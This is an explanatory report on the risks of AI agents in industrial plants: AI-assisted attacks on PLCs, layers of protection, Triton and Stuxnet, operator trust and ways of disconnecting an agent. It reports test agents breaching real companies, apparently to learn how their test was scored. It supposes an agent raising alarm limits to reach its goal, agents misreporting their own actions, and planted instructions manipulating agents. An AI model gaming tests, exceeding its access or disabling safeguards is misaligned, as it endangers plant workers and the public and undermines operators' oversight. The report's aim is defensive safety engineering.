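Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, a Turkish news report, gives "full success" rates of only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent for the three best models. This was presumably a stricter score than the one for workable plans, which would mean that most of the workable plans were deficient in some way. Even a full success was a plan on paper or in a simulation, so neither rate is the chance of damaging a plant. Frenos itself said it had not shown that AI could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

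Equipment may behave unexpectedly during an attack. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* describes how researchers at the security company Forescout used AI to adapt an attack from one PLC to another. They succeeded, but the work needed a lot of expert help, and the final stage cost more than $500 in model fees. When they tried to take the attack further, they left the PLC unusable.

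Forescout concluded that, for now, most attackers would find easier methods. But the ruined controller weakens the argument that damage is unlikely because few attackers have the necessary knowledge. An attacker may need to understand refrigeration to destroy a compressor on purpose, but can disable a controller through ignorance. If that controller was keeping a tank from overflowing, the plant has lost that control loop, whatever the attacker intended.

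Attackers are also using AI-generated code against controllers outside the laboratory. On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned of a campaign against Siemens controllers in the United States that used AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), a summary for water utilities, reports that the agencies stress the threat is active rather than theoretical. The agencies describe attackers doing reconnaissance and developing attack capabilities, which come before physical damage but don't always lead to it.

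### Physical disruption that nobody has attributed to AI

Attackers disrupted American water utilities in July 2026 without advanced knowledge of water treatment. The FBI and EPA's public warning, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), covers incidents that utilities in at least seven states had reported since 27 July. The attackers reached the controllers over the internet and changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, so staff could no longer monitor or control the connected equipment. The reported effects included flooding and a loss of water pressure that could let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

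Turan (2026), in *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota*, reports that a coordinated attack affected more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. One treatment plant went offline for a few hours, according to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure*. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* gives the national figure for that month. Some utilities had to run equipment by hand or tell customers to boil their water. Many of these attacks may have had no physical effect, so the July figure is not comparable with Waterfall's 57 for all of 2025. It does show how quickly attempts can increase when an attacker has a motive and a method that works at many sites.

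In the same month, a British power plant was offline for four days. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) traces the story to the Telegraph's sources, who blamed Iranian hackers. Energy minister Michael Shanks confirmed that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator", but did not name it. ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant* describes it as a gas generator. A government spokesperson told LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days* that the wider energy system was never at risk.

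The British plant may have shut down without anything breaking. James Griffiths, a former adviser to the intelligence agency GCHQ, noted that nobody had published how the attack happened. Staff might have spent the four days on repairs, or only on checking that the plant was safe to restart.

No one has publicly attributed the American or British disruptions to AI, but they weaken the simple argument that physical damage is unlikely because few attackers understand the industrial process. Changing a password can cause a flood if it locks staff out of a controller that runs a pump. The FBI and EPA explain that the effect depended on what each PLC did and whether staff could switch to manual operation. Attackers who don't know the process can't easily predict the effects of their changes, but some of those changes will still do harm.

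AI could make such attacks more common even if it adds nothing to their technique. The FBI and EPA warn that contractors often install similar equipment and network settings for several customers, so an attacker who succeeds at one site may succeed at others. An agent could look for those similarities and adapt the attack to small differences between sites, which would otherwise take a person's time. Investigators might not be able to tell that an agent had done this, because the PLC receives the same message whether a person or an agent wrote it. Dragos had more evidence in Monterrey, where it could examine the attacker's scripts.

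### When agents cause harm unintentionally

In 2026, agents from two AI laboratories entered real companies' systems during tests. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and found in its August report that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it, apparently mainly to learn how their test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests.

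Leo Simonovich, who leads industrial cyber security at Siemens Energy, argues in the trade magazine POWER that infrastructure operators should treat such incidents as near-misses. In safety engineering, a near-miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a dropped tool that lands beside a worker. For the companies involved, these were real breaches. Simonovich argues that the agents attacked them as a side effect of pursuing another goal, and that the next system in the way could belong to a power company. He contrasts the minutes AI needs to exploit a weakness with the months infrastructure companies need to discover and recover from an incident.

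The comparison is useful but limited. The agents were taking cyber security tests, so they had tools and tasks that involved breaking into computers. An agent that schedules a water company's pumps normally has neither. Recovery can also be faster than he suggests. The British generator was back after four days, and the Minnesota treatment plant after a few hours.

The near-miss argument is strongest as a reason for plants to check for the same causes. In these tests, the laboratories wrongly expected certain boundaries to hold. A plant can check whether its agent has an unintended network connection or more permissions than its task needs. It can also consider what the agent might do when a limit blocks its goal. For example, an agent told to reduce the pumping bill might find that an alarm keeps interrupting its cheapest schedule, and raise the alarm limit if its account allows this. That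 would remove a warning operators depend on, even if the agent intended no harm.

Ordinary errors are probably a greater risk at most plants than attackers or agents that leave their assigned systems. CISA and ASD's ACSC give two examples in their guidance on AI in operational technology (OT): process models that drift over time and AI that bypasses a safety process.

Even a low error rate can matter because an agent may send many commands. Suppose an agent makes 20 setpoint changes a day, or 7,300 a year, and one in 1,000 would cause damage if nothing stopped it. That is about seven dangerous commands a year. If software checks and operators catch 99 per cent of them, the plant can expect damage about once in 14 years:

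7,300 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.073 damaging commands a year.

At the same rates, 500 similar plants would have about 36 damaging events a year. The inputs are invented, and each could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The example illustrates how a risk that looks small to one plant manager can still cause regular accidents across an industry.

None of the incidents described above is a confirmed case of a plant's own agent damaging the plant's equipment. This is only weak evidence that such damage is rare. Judging by the SANS survey, fewer than one in ten organisations had an AI system with write access, and many of those systems may not be agents. If an agent does damage equipment, the company may record only a failed pump and never examine the command that overloaded it.

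### Rough likelihoods for 2027

There is too little evidence to calculate how likely an agent is to cause damage. The table gives rough judgements about what will happen at least once, anywhere in the world, during 2027.

| Event | Likelihood in 2027 | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators publicly confirm that AI helped attackers to disrupt a physical process | About 60 per cent | They may not find or publish evidence of AI's role |
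| An attacker's agent, working mostly alone, destroys major equipment | About 10 per cent | It needs access, knowledge of the process and an attacker willing to cause the damage |
| A plant's own agent causes a stoppage, a spill or minor damage | About 80 per cent | Few plants may give agents enough control |
| A plant's own agent seriously injures someone or destroys major equipment | About 5 per cent | Plants rarely give agents control of the most dangerous equipment, and separate protection may stop the harm |

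The first estimate is fairly high because attackers already use AI-generated scripts against controllers and can cause disruption with simple changes. The second is much lower because the clearest real case, Monterrey, got no further than a login screen. The estimates for a plant's own agent differ widely because most bad commands are likely to waste energy or stop a machine rather than break it. The public may never hear about most minor events.

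Better open-weight models would raise the estimates for attackers. OpenAI said it had banned the accounts linked to the Mexican intrusions, but no supplier can cut off an attacker who runs a model on their own computer. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the Astra models' cyber capabilities during 2027. The estimates for a plant's own agent would rise if more plants granted write access before testing their checks.

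The likelihood for any one plant is far lower than these worldwide figures. If AI made attacks with physical impact ten times as common as in 2025, there would be one attack a year for every 175 plants, again assuming 100,000 plants. The likelihood varies widely between plants. A small waterworks with an internet-facing PLC and a default password could be much more likely to suffer such an attack than a chemical plant whose controllers can't be reached from outside, although an attack on the chemical plant could do far more harm.

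## Whether safety systems and operators would stop the harm

Engineers who design hazardous plants expect valves to stick, sensors to fail and tired operators to give wrong commands, so they include equipment to stop such errors from becoming accidents. A bad command from an AI agent should therefore end in a trip (an automatic shutdown), with some lost production but no injuries. If so, a plant has little need for a special plan for incidents involving agents.

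The strongest objection to such planning is that safety systems and operators would stop the harm. Most protective equipment responds to the condition of the process, whatever the source of the command. A sensor near the top of a tank detects high water whether an agent misread a tariff, followed instructions planted in a ticket or belongs to an attacker. The engineers who installed the sensor only had to foresee that the tank could overfill, not what would cause it.

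### Layers of protection

Engineers call these defences layers of protection. The first is usually a set of limits in the ordinary controller, which might reject a pump speed below a minimum or open a drain when the level gets too high. If the level keeps rising, an alarm prompts an operator to act. If the operator doesn't act, the safety instrumented system trips the process automatically. Mechanical devices come last. For example, a spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure is high enough to push it open. The valve needs neither electricity nor software, so no command can change the pressure at which it opens.

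Some defences work only after the liquid has escaped. A bund, which is a wall around a tank, can hold a spill, but it can't contain the vapour that rises from spilled petrol.

HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets three conditions a device must meet to count as a layer of protection. It must be able to prevent the harm, it must be independent of the other layers and of whatever started the problem, and the plant must be able to check that it still works. To prevent the harm, it has to detect the danger, determine what to do and do it in time. A second level sensor with a siren only detects the danger. It becomes a layer when an operator knows how to respond and has a valve or pump that will stop the flow.

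HSE also does not count software that reminds operators a tank is nearly full as a separate layer of protection, because it relies on the same operator who has to stop the filling. By the same reasoning, an agent that watches the level and messages the operator would be convenient but would not add a layer of protection.

### Multiplying the chances of failure

Layer-of-protection analysis estimates how often a problem will get past every safety layer and cause an accident. Engineers multiply the number of times a year the problem occurs by each layer's probability of failing when needed.

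In an example from HSE, a person does a task once a week and makes a particular error 1 per cent of the time. This gives 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 errors a year, or about one every two years. Suppose the task is setting a pump's speed, an agent now does it with the same error rate, and each error would overfill a tank if nothing stopped it. The table adds three layers of protection.

| Event or layer | Probability that the layer fails | Overflows a year if no later layer exists | Roughly once in |
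|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pump speed | – | 0.52 | 2 years |
| Alarm and operator | 0.1 | 0.052 | 19 years |
| Trip | 0.02 | 0.00104 | 960 years |
| Overflow pipe | 0.01 | 0.0000104 | 96,000 years |

The figure for the alarm comes from general HSE guidance, where HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about 1 time in 10. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a failure rate of 1 in 100 may be achievable. If a plant claims a rate better than 1 in 10, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes the alarm and its operator as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a much higher standard.

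The figure for the trip depends on how often staff test it. A high-level switch may sit unused for years, so nobody notices a fault until the tank overfills or someone tests the switch. If the switch breaks on average once in 25 years and staff test it every year, it has been broken for half a year on average when they find the fault. The chance that it is broken at any moment is therefore about 0.5 ÷ 25 = 0.02. If they test it every five years, the chance rises to about 2.5 ÷ 25 = 0.1, and the trip is no more reliable than the alarm.

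The multiplication supports the objection. Even an agent that makes a dangerous error every two years would cause an overflow only once in many centuries, if the layers work as the calculation assumes. But the 1 per cent error rate is an invented figure for a human task, and an agent's could be far higher. Setting the pump speed daily instead of weekly, at the same error rate, would also raise every frequency in the table sevenfold, even with the same alarm and trip.

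A plant can't assume that its agent almost never errs. HSE doesn't accept claims that an ordinary control system fails less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless engineers treat that system as safety equipment. A plant could hardly justify assuming a lower failure rate for an agent that changes a control system's settings.

### When one cause defeats several layers

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the alarm and the controller use the same level sensor, a stuck sensor can give the controller a wrong reading and keep the alarm from sounding. In the simplest form of the analysis, HSE gives no credit to a layer that shares a sensor, a valve or an operator with another layer or the original fault. In the table's example, removing the alarm would make an overflow ten times as likely.

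An agent can be a shared cause. Suppose its account can change the pump speed, the alarm limit and the trip limit, and that in 1 of every 20 dangerous errors it also sets both limits too high. This could happen if it works from the wrong tank's data sheet. In those cases nothing stops the overflow. In the other 19, the alarm and trip fail together only 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 of the time. Without the overflow pipe, the total is:

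0.52 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.002) = about 0.027 overflows a year.

That is one spill in 37 years instead of one in 960. A trip that is ten times more reliable would only stretch the 37 years to 38, while removing the agent's access to the limits would restore the interval to 960 years. The overflow pipe protects equally well with or without that access, because the agent can't alter it. With the pipe in place, the plant could expect a spill about once in 3,700 years even if the agent kept its access.

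A shared cause doesn't have to be technical. In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed and the vapour exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck, and a separate high-level switch that should have stopped the filling didn't work. According to an analysis published by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, the company that installed and maintained the switch did not understand that its design was unsuitable as independent overfill protection. A calculation that counted the switch as a layer of protection would have been wrong from the day it was installed.

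Plants could make the same kind of mistake by giving one agent several jobs. If an agent sets the pump speed, decides which alarms need an operator's attention and schedules tests of the trip, then one misunderstanding about the tank can affect all three.

### How many minutes operators need

Whether a layer works also depends on time. In the overflow example, the tank has 10 cubic metres of free space when the agent slows the pump. Suppose an alarm sounds when 5 cubic metres are left, and a trip starts to close the inlet when 1 cubic metre is left.

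| | Agent slows the pump | Agent slows the pump and the inflow doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 10 minutes | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Trip acts | 18 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Tank overflows if nothing stops it | 20 minutes | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| Time from alarm to overflow | 10 minutes | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Time from trip to overflow | 2 minutes | 40 seconds |

HSE divides the response to an alarm into observing it, diagnosing the problem, planning what to do and acting, all of which must fit into the time available. Observing takes seconds if someone is at the screen. Diagnosing may take longer if an agent has, for example, slowed a pump, because nobody on the shift made the change. Acting may mean clicking on a valve, or radioing a colleague who has to walk to it. HSE warns against counting on the alarm if the operator would have to consult a supervisor first.

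Published response times suggest that 3 minutes 20 seconds is too short. In one worked example for a fuel tank, HSE allows five minutes from the alarm until the flow stops completely. In another, a company timed its own emergency exercises and adopted a cautious ten minutes for every tank. Inspenet reports that under the American Petroleum Institute's standard for petroleum tanks, a company that hasn't calculated a time for a particular tank must assume at least 15, 30, 45 or 60 minutes, depending on the tank's category. PROCESS Worldwide explains that this time covers detecting the level, raising the alarm and stopping the flow.

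The slower case allows ten minutes for a response, which is above HSE's five-minute minimum and equal to the company's ten-minute minimum, but below the shortest American default. These figures are for large fuel tanks, where a spill can cause an explosion, and an operator sitting beside a valve switch could respond faster. But a plant that relies on a response within 3 minutes 20 seconds should have timed its operators doing it, including its newest operator on a night shift.

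The trip may also be too slow. HSE allows 2 minutes for a trip to stop the flow, which includes time to close a second valve from the control room if the first one fails. Its examples assume that the tank keeps filling at the full rate until the flow stops. In the slower case, 2 minutes at 0.5 cubic metres a minute fills the last cubic metre exactly, leaving no margin. In the faster case, 3 cubic metres enter a space of 1, so the tank overflows even though the trip has worked. A valve that shuts in 20 seconds would prevent the overflow, but HSE also wants shut-off valves to close in a way that avoids pressure surges in the pipes.

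Engineers can use the response times to work out the levels at which to set the alarm and trip. The worst case for this tank is an inflow of 2 cubic metres a minute with the pump stopped. At that rate, the 2 minutes allowed for the trip require 4 cubic metres of free space, and the 5 minutes allowed for the alarm require another 10, so the alarm should sound with 14 cubic metres left. The tank had only 10 cubic metres left when the agent acted, so by this standard it was already too full, and the agent should not have been allowed to slow the pump.

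### The Triton attack

The calculations so far have covered faults and mistakes, but an attacker can also target the protective layers, as happened at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in 2017. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that the intruders moved through the office and industrial networks to the safety instrumented system. There they installed the Triton malware, which altered the software in the safety controllers' memory and gave them complete remote control of the system.

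The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes a US indictment of an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. The indictment alleges that the conspirators meant the plant to be able to run unsafely while appearing normal. These allegations remain unproven.

The attackers' plan failed because their malware had bugs. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and the people investigating that shutdown found the intruders. According to the indictment, there were two automatic emergency shutdowns. The first evidently did not remove the attackers, since the FBI dates the malware's use to both June and August 2017. After the August attack, they got back into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

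The objection has some support, because the safety system did trip, nobody was hurt, and the malware worked only on one controller model with particular software versions. An attacker would need to do new work for each kind of safety system. But the attackers' programming error caused the trip, not a dangerous condition in the plant. Without that error, the controllers might have shown no sign of a problem until the plant needed them.

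Triton also shows a limit of this calculation, which is that a failure probability of 1 in 50 assumes the device fails at random. If someone disables the trip before raising the level, it is certain to fail, and multiplying by 0.02 understates the risk by a factor of 50. The calculation is still useful for an agent's mistakes and for attackers who can't reach the safety system, so a plant's confidence in the result should depend heavily on how well it has isolated that system.

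The FBI recommends putting safety systems on isolated networks and using one-way gateways to pass their data to other software. It also recommends keeping the computers that program safety controllers off every other network, and showing an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a controller's key switch is in programming mode. A plant that follows this advice can let an agent read the safety system's measurements without giving it a way to change them.

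### Harm that doesn't cause a trip

A safety instrumented system acts on the particular measurements its designers chose. It can do nothing about harm that doesn't show up in them.

Safety systems and operators may not notice slow wear. Suppose an agent follows electricity prices so closely that it starts a pump 48 times a day instead of 4, and the pump's electrical switch lasts for 100,000 starts. The switch would then last less than 6 years instead of about 68, which is longer than the plant's own life. Every start is within the limits, the water level stays in its normal range and no alarm sounds. If maintenance staff still expect the old lifetime, the switch may fail when they have no spare.

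Stuxnet did this kind of damage deliberately. Security researchers discovered the malware in 2010 and found that it sabotaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. It changed their speed for short periods, separated by weeks of normal running. The centrifuges broke more often than expected, which could look like poor manufacturing.

An agent can also make a product dangerous without damaging the plant. If it adds too much water to a concrete mix, the beams come out weak, and the people at risk are those in a building that uses them, perhaps years later. The mixer runs normally, so a safety trip on its motor would not catch the error, but a laboratory test of each batch might.

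In other cases each value is acceptable but the combination is dangerous. PLCBench's simulated heated tank could be both too full and too hot without triggering the response that would have cooled it. Safety systems handle such cases better than range checks on commands, because a high-temperature trip works whichever combination of settings caused the heat. But they can't respond to a dangerous result that nobody measures. For example, an agent might run a paint oven at full load while slowing the ventilation fan to save power, with both settings within their limits. Solvent vapour would build up and could explode without warning unless the oven has a vapour detector or an interlock with the fan.

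A protective device may also work and still leave other equipment exposed, as the relief valves did at the refrigeration plant in Israel.

### What a trip costs

A trip that prevents an accident can create a problem elsewhere in the plant. If the tank's inlet closes while the upstream process is sending 120 cubic metres an hour, the liquid backs up. If an upstream vessel has 20 cubic metres of spare room, operators have ten minutes before it overflows. HSE's guidance on overfill protection explicitly excludes the effects of automatic shutdowns on continuous processes, so each plant has to work out those effects for itself.

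A reactor's safe state may also depend on emergency cooling or a chemical that stops the reaction. HSE notes that such active measures depend heavily on power and other supplies, which the same incident might have interrupted. Restarting has its own hazards because staff do it less often than normal running, temperatures and pressures are changing, and some alarms are not yet meaningful.

The response to a trip can give an attacker an opening. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) modelled a simulated chemical plant where safety procedures had side effects, such as a temporary diagnostic connection or a controller in maintenance mode. A planning program searched for routes to a critical failure and found one only when the model included these safety responses as well as attacks and equipment faults. The researchers then carried out every step of that route on their test bench.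 Their attacker started with a foothold in the office network and could exploit the safety procedures but not change them.

Frequent trips may also weaken the protection. If an agent's low-cost pumping schedule trips a tank every few weeks, frustrated operators may bypass the trip to keep production going. HSE says overrides should not be used while a tank is filling. If one is unavoidable, HSE calls for a risk assessment, a time limit, an authorised signature and a record that passes to the next shift. It also rules out automatically resetting a valve or pump after a trip. An agent should have no permission to override or reset a trip, because it might treat a closed valve as an obstacle to its task and reopen it.

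### Whether operators can trust their screens

The alarm layer depends on operators seeing what the process is doing, and Stuxnet showed that malware can hide this from them. While it changed the centrifuges' speed, it sent the monitoring system readings recorded during normal operation, so operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

American operators have faced a cruder version in 2026. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory written with other US agencies, first warned in April that attackers were altering the data on operators' displays. More seriously, an update on 22 July reported that the attackers had changed and deleted parts of the controllers' programs, which disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic and let systems enter unsafe conditions without warning to operators.

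According to the FBI, at one site the attackers loaded a program that kept the instructions downstream equipment needed but overrode those that held the process within safe limits. Operators would have had little reason to suspect anything, since the rest of the plant kept working.

The shared cause in the calculation was also present in real plants. The controller's limits, the alarm and the display all depended on the same programmable logic controller (PLC), so one intrusion could defeat all three. The reported effects were operational disruption and, in a few cases, financial loss. The controllers listed in the advisory are ordinary PLCs, so a plant with a separate safety instrumented system would still have had that protection, though a small waterworks may not have such a system.

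### Measuring without the screen

Operators who doubt a screen need a measurement that reaches them by another route. This could be a glass tube on the side of the tank or a second sensor wired directly to its own dial in the control room. But if both sensors report through the same supervisory system, an intruder who controls that system can falsify both readings.

The table lists what each instrument would show if the true level were 2.90 metres. In this example, the glass tube shares a connecting pipe with the main sensor, as can happen on real tanks.

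| What has gone wrong | Operators' screen | Second sensor with its own dial | Glass tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder has frozen the display | 2.00 metres | 2.90 metres | 2.90 metres |
| The main sensor has stuck | 2.00 metres | 2.90 metres | 2.90 metres |
| The shared pipe has blocked | 2.00 metres | 2.90 metres | 2.00 metres |

In the last row, two of the three instruments agree and both are wrong. Relying on the majority is therefore a poor way to settle a disagreement between instruments. Operators should assume that the most dangerous plausible reading is true until they know why the others differ.

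HSE suggests automating part of this comparison with an alarm that sounds when the ordinary level gauge and the trip's own sensor disagree. The alarm could sound well before the tank is full. It works for a stuck sensor as well as for an attack, provided it doesn't run on a controller that the attacker has changed.

Operators can also check the readings against each other. If the screen shows 120 cubic metres an hour entering the tank and 30 leaving, the volume should be rising by 1.5 cubic metres a minute. If the displayed level stays at 2.00 metres for five minutes, at least one of the readings is false. This check needs no extra equipment, but it fails against an attacker who replays a complete set of old readings, as Stuxnet did, because those readings agree with each other.

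Physical inspection is hard to falsify but would often be too slow in a case like the faster overflow. Going near the equipment may also be dangerous. For petrol tanks, HSE requires that staff can detect and stop an overflow without going near the vapour cloud. Inspection is most useful during a slow incident, or after a trip, when staff need to know which valves are actually open before they restart. HSE gives credit only for checks that a written procedure requires, since informal ones tend to lapse.

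### Why an agent's own account isn't enough

After a suspicious event, an operator may be tempted to ask the agent what it did, because it answers in seconds and in plain language. If the agent reports that it set the pump to half speed and that the level is steady at 2.00 metres, the operator might reasonably feel reassured.

The agent may be repeating a false reading. It probably took the level from the same database that feeds the operator's screens, so if an intruder froze that value, the agent and the operator both saw the same false level. HSE says human checkers likewise offer no benefit if they use the information source that caused the original error.

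The agent's report of its own actions may also be wrong. A language model writes explanations as it writes any other text, by producing plausible words, and it may report sending a command that it planned but never sent. An attacker who plants instructions to manipulate the agent could also specify what it tells the operators.

HSE grades checks on four levels, according to how much the checker depends on the person who did the work. The table applies these levels to the agent's claim about the tank.

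| Dependence on the agent | Example of a check | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | A second agent reads the first agent's summary | None |
| High | A second agent queries the same database | Catches a misquoted figure but not a false reading |
| Moderate | An operator compares the level with the flows | Catches a frozen level unless the flows are false too |
| Low | A technician reads a glass tube with its own connection to the tank | Reveals the true level unless the tube itself has failed |

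Adding more agents therefore does little if they all read the same data. People can create the same problem without noticing. If the agent tells a technician which valve it closed, the technician can confirm that the valve is shut but not that it was the right one to shut. HSE gives the equivalent example of a worker who tells a colleague which valve to check. To avoid this, the technician should first use the plant's drawings to find out which valve ought to be closed.

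The agent's account is still worth saving because it can show investigators what the agent was trying to do and what it had read, which a pressure gauge cannot. They should use the gateway and PLC records to determine what the agent sent, and a measurement that the agent could neither change nor supply to determine what happened to the water.

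## Whether disconnecting the agent makes the plant safer

An operator who finds the tank filling, whatever the agent reports, will probably want to disconnect the agent at once. The main argument for doing so is that an agent can act quickly. It can send several commands while a person is still reading the first, and in Booz Allen's test a model reached the control zone in just over 16 minutes. If an attacker is behind the agent, they could also use each extra minute of access to change something else, such as an alarm limit.

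The argument for checking first is that the process may depend on the agent or on the connection that someone is about to cut. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, warns that aggressively isolating plant systems can disrupt critical processes and lead to safety incidents or shutdowns. Zero trust security assumes an intruder is already inside the network and normally favours restricting access, so the warning carries more weight than it would from someone who only wanted to keep production going.

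### The tank after disconnection

In the slower overflow example, the tank has 10 cubic metres of free space and gains 0.5 cubic metres a minute once the agent has slowed the pump. Suppose the security team revokes the agent's access at minute 5. The tank has gained 2.5 cubic metres, so 7.5 remain. The controller keeps the last pump speed it received, and the remaining space lasts:

7.5 ÷ 0.5 = 15 minutes.

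The tank still overflows at minute 20, as it would have if nobody had noticed. To prevent this, someone has to speed up the pump or reduce the inflow. Restoring the pump to 60 cubic metres an hour stops the level rising, but the tank stays 2.5 cubic metres fuller than before. To remove that extra volume in ten minutes, the pump would have to run at 75 cubic metres an hour.

Disconnecting the agent helps if it was about to make things worse. If the agent would have stopped the pump completely at minute 6, with 7 cubic metres of space left in the tank, the tank would have filled at 1 cubic metre a minute and overflowed at minute 13. Revoking the agent's access at minute 5 gives operators seven more minutes to act.

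The agent may also have been about to return the pump to its earlier speed. If it planned to slow the pump for only 12 minutes, while electricity was expensive, the tank would have gained 6 cubic metres and not overflowed. Revoking the agent's access at minute 5 would then cause the spill unless someone restored the pump's speed.

Operators usually can't tell which of these the agent intended. If they take over the pump at the same time as they disconnect the agent, they don't need to know, because the level stops rising in either case. It is reasonable to disconnect the agent first and investigate afterwards, but operators also need to take over the pump before they investigate.

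### Five ways to stop an agent

"Turn the agent off" can mean at least five different actions:

| Action | What continues | What the plant loses | Plants that can bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model | Commands already sent, the agent's account, other agents | The agent's unfinished plan and perhaps its temporary memory | Most plants whose controllers work without it |
| Revoke its credentials | The model, stored schedules, perhaps sessions already open | Any data the agent supplied through that account | Plants where the agent has its own account |
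| Cut the network | Local control loops and the panels on the equipment | Remote views, remote commands, shared measurements | Plants with staff on site and controllers that need no outside data |
| Return equipment to conventional or manual control | The process, probably less efficiently | The agent's optimisation and, in manual mode, automatic correction | Plants with a working older program, or slow processes and enough trained staff |
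| Shut the process down | Stored heat and pressure, some reactions, inflow from upstream | Production or a public service | Plants with a tested shutdown and customers who can wait |

Stopping the model, revoking its credentials and cutting the network all limit who can send commands, but they don't reset a pump whose speed the agent has already changed. A person or a conventional controller has to restore the old speed, or the equipment has to be shut down.

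Stopping the model is quick, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has copied the agent's password. Revoking the credentials shuts out both the agent and anyone else using its account, although not always immediately. Some systems check a password only at login and then issue a token, a temporary pass used for later requests. If the token is valid for an hour and the system can't cancel it, blocking the account five minutes after login could leave the agent with 55 minutes of access.

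Cutting the network stops the commands even if nobody knows which account is sending them. It also cuts off more than the other options do, since the operators' screens may use the same cables. CISA suggests that "soft segmentation", which divides the network at a carefully chosen point, may be a better first step than full isolation. For the tank, engineers could block the agent's gateway from writing to the pump controller but still let level readings through.

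The disconnection method also has to work when other systems have failed. Atos' article *Securing agentic AI in OT and critical infrastructure* argues that a kill switch is useless if it depends on the compromised route it is meant to control. For example, if the only stop button is on the supplier's website, a plant can't use it after cutting its internet connection. An attacker who holds the administrator's account could also switch the agent back on. Atos is an IT services company that sells security services, and its article offers no test results, but the argument is sound. A labelled switch that cuts power to the agent's gateway would meet the requirement if nothing else in the plant relies on that gateway.

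Under conventional control, the PLC corrects the level by its usual rule and the operator only supervises, whereas under manual control a person has to make every correction. One operator may manage a few slow tanks manually, but not a reactor whose temperature changes in seconds. The SANS survey suggests that few plants could run under manual control for long.

Shutting down the plant has the largest immediate cost, and it isn't always the safest choice. A reaction may continue to produce heat after the feed stops, so it still needs cooling. A shutdown also doesn't remove an intruder's access, so the intruder may still have it when the plant restarts.

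### What equipment does when commands stop

Engineers decide in advance what a controller does when it loses contact with the system that sends its setpoints. One option is to hold the last value, as in the tank example. This suits a short network fault because the process continues undisturbed, but it is a poor choice if the last value was safe for only a few minutes.

Another option is a timeout. Suppose the pump controller returns to 60 cubic metres an hour if it receives no message from the agent for two minutes. If the security team revokes the agent's access at minute 5, the pump speeds up at minute 7 without anyone having to intervene. By then the tank has gained 3.5 cubic metres.

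A timeout works only if it receives a regular signal, and an agent that changes a setpoint three times a day normally sends nothing for hours. Its software would have to send a "still connected" message every few seconds. That message is weak evidence that the agent is working, since the software could keep sending it after the model had stopped responding. The default value can also be wrong. For example, returning the pump to its normal speed protects this tank but could overfill one downstream. For a valve that supplies cooling water to a reactor, holding the last position may be safer than any fixed default.

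Engineers therefore need to know the setting for each device the agent can command, including factory defaults nobody has checked. They can find out by disconnecting the agent, either during a planned outage or on spare equipment, and watching what each device does.

### Half-finished sequences, queued commands and other agents

Stopping an agent between two steps can leave equipment in a condition that neither a conventional program nor an operator expects. Suppose an agent in a dairy cleans a pipe by filling it with caustic solution and then flushing it with water. If someone stops the agent after the filling step, the pipe still holds caustic solution, but the valves are in permitted positions and the pressure is normal. A conventional program that checks only the valves and pressure could send milk into the pipe.

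Engineers can avoid this by putting the whole cleaning sequence in the PLC and letting the agent only request a start. The PLC then completes the flush even if the agent goes offline. If the agent has to direct the steps, each step should end in a state the plant can maintain, and the controller as well as the agent should record the current step.

Commands can also take effect after the agent that issued them has been disconnected. For example, the agent might store a series of setpoint changes in the supervisory system for the evening. Revoking the agent's account partway through doesn't cancel the remaining changes, because the supervisory system sends them under its own account. Staff have to find the agent's entries and remove or suspend them. Deleting the whole queue would be quicker but could also delete an operator's command to reopen a valve after maintenance.

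If several agents share the work, stopping one may not stop the behaviour. A coordinating program may treat the missing agent as a crash and start a new copy with the same instructions. Another agent may have read the same planted text. Even an agent that did nothing wrong may interfere. For example, one that buys electricity may detect that the pump has returned to full speed, treat this as an error and slow it down again. The list of what depends on an agent should therefore include other agents, and the plant needs a way to block writes from all of them at once.

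### Transferring control without a jump

Returning to conventional control, even when it is the right decision, can disturb the process if the controller's calculated output differs greatly from the equipment's current position. In the water tank with the 2.00-metre setpoint, for example, the PLC opens the inlet valve to 40 per cent, plus one percentage point for each centimetre the level is below the setpoint.

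Suppose an agent has held the valve in manual at 20 per cent and the level has fallen to 1.60 metres. When an operator switches back to automatic, the PLC calculates:

40 + 40 = 80 per cent open.

The valve opens from 20 to 80 per cent as fast as its drive allows, and the inflow rises from 20 to 80 litres a second. With a long supply pipe, this could cause a pressure surge or take water from other users.

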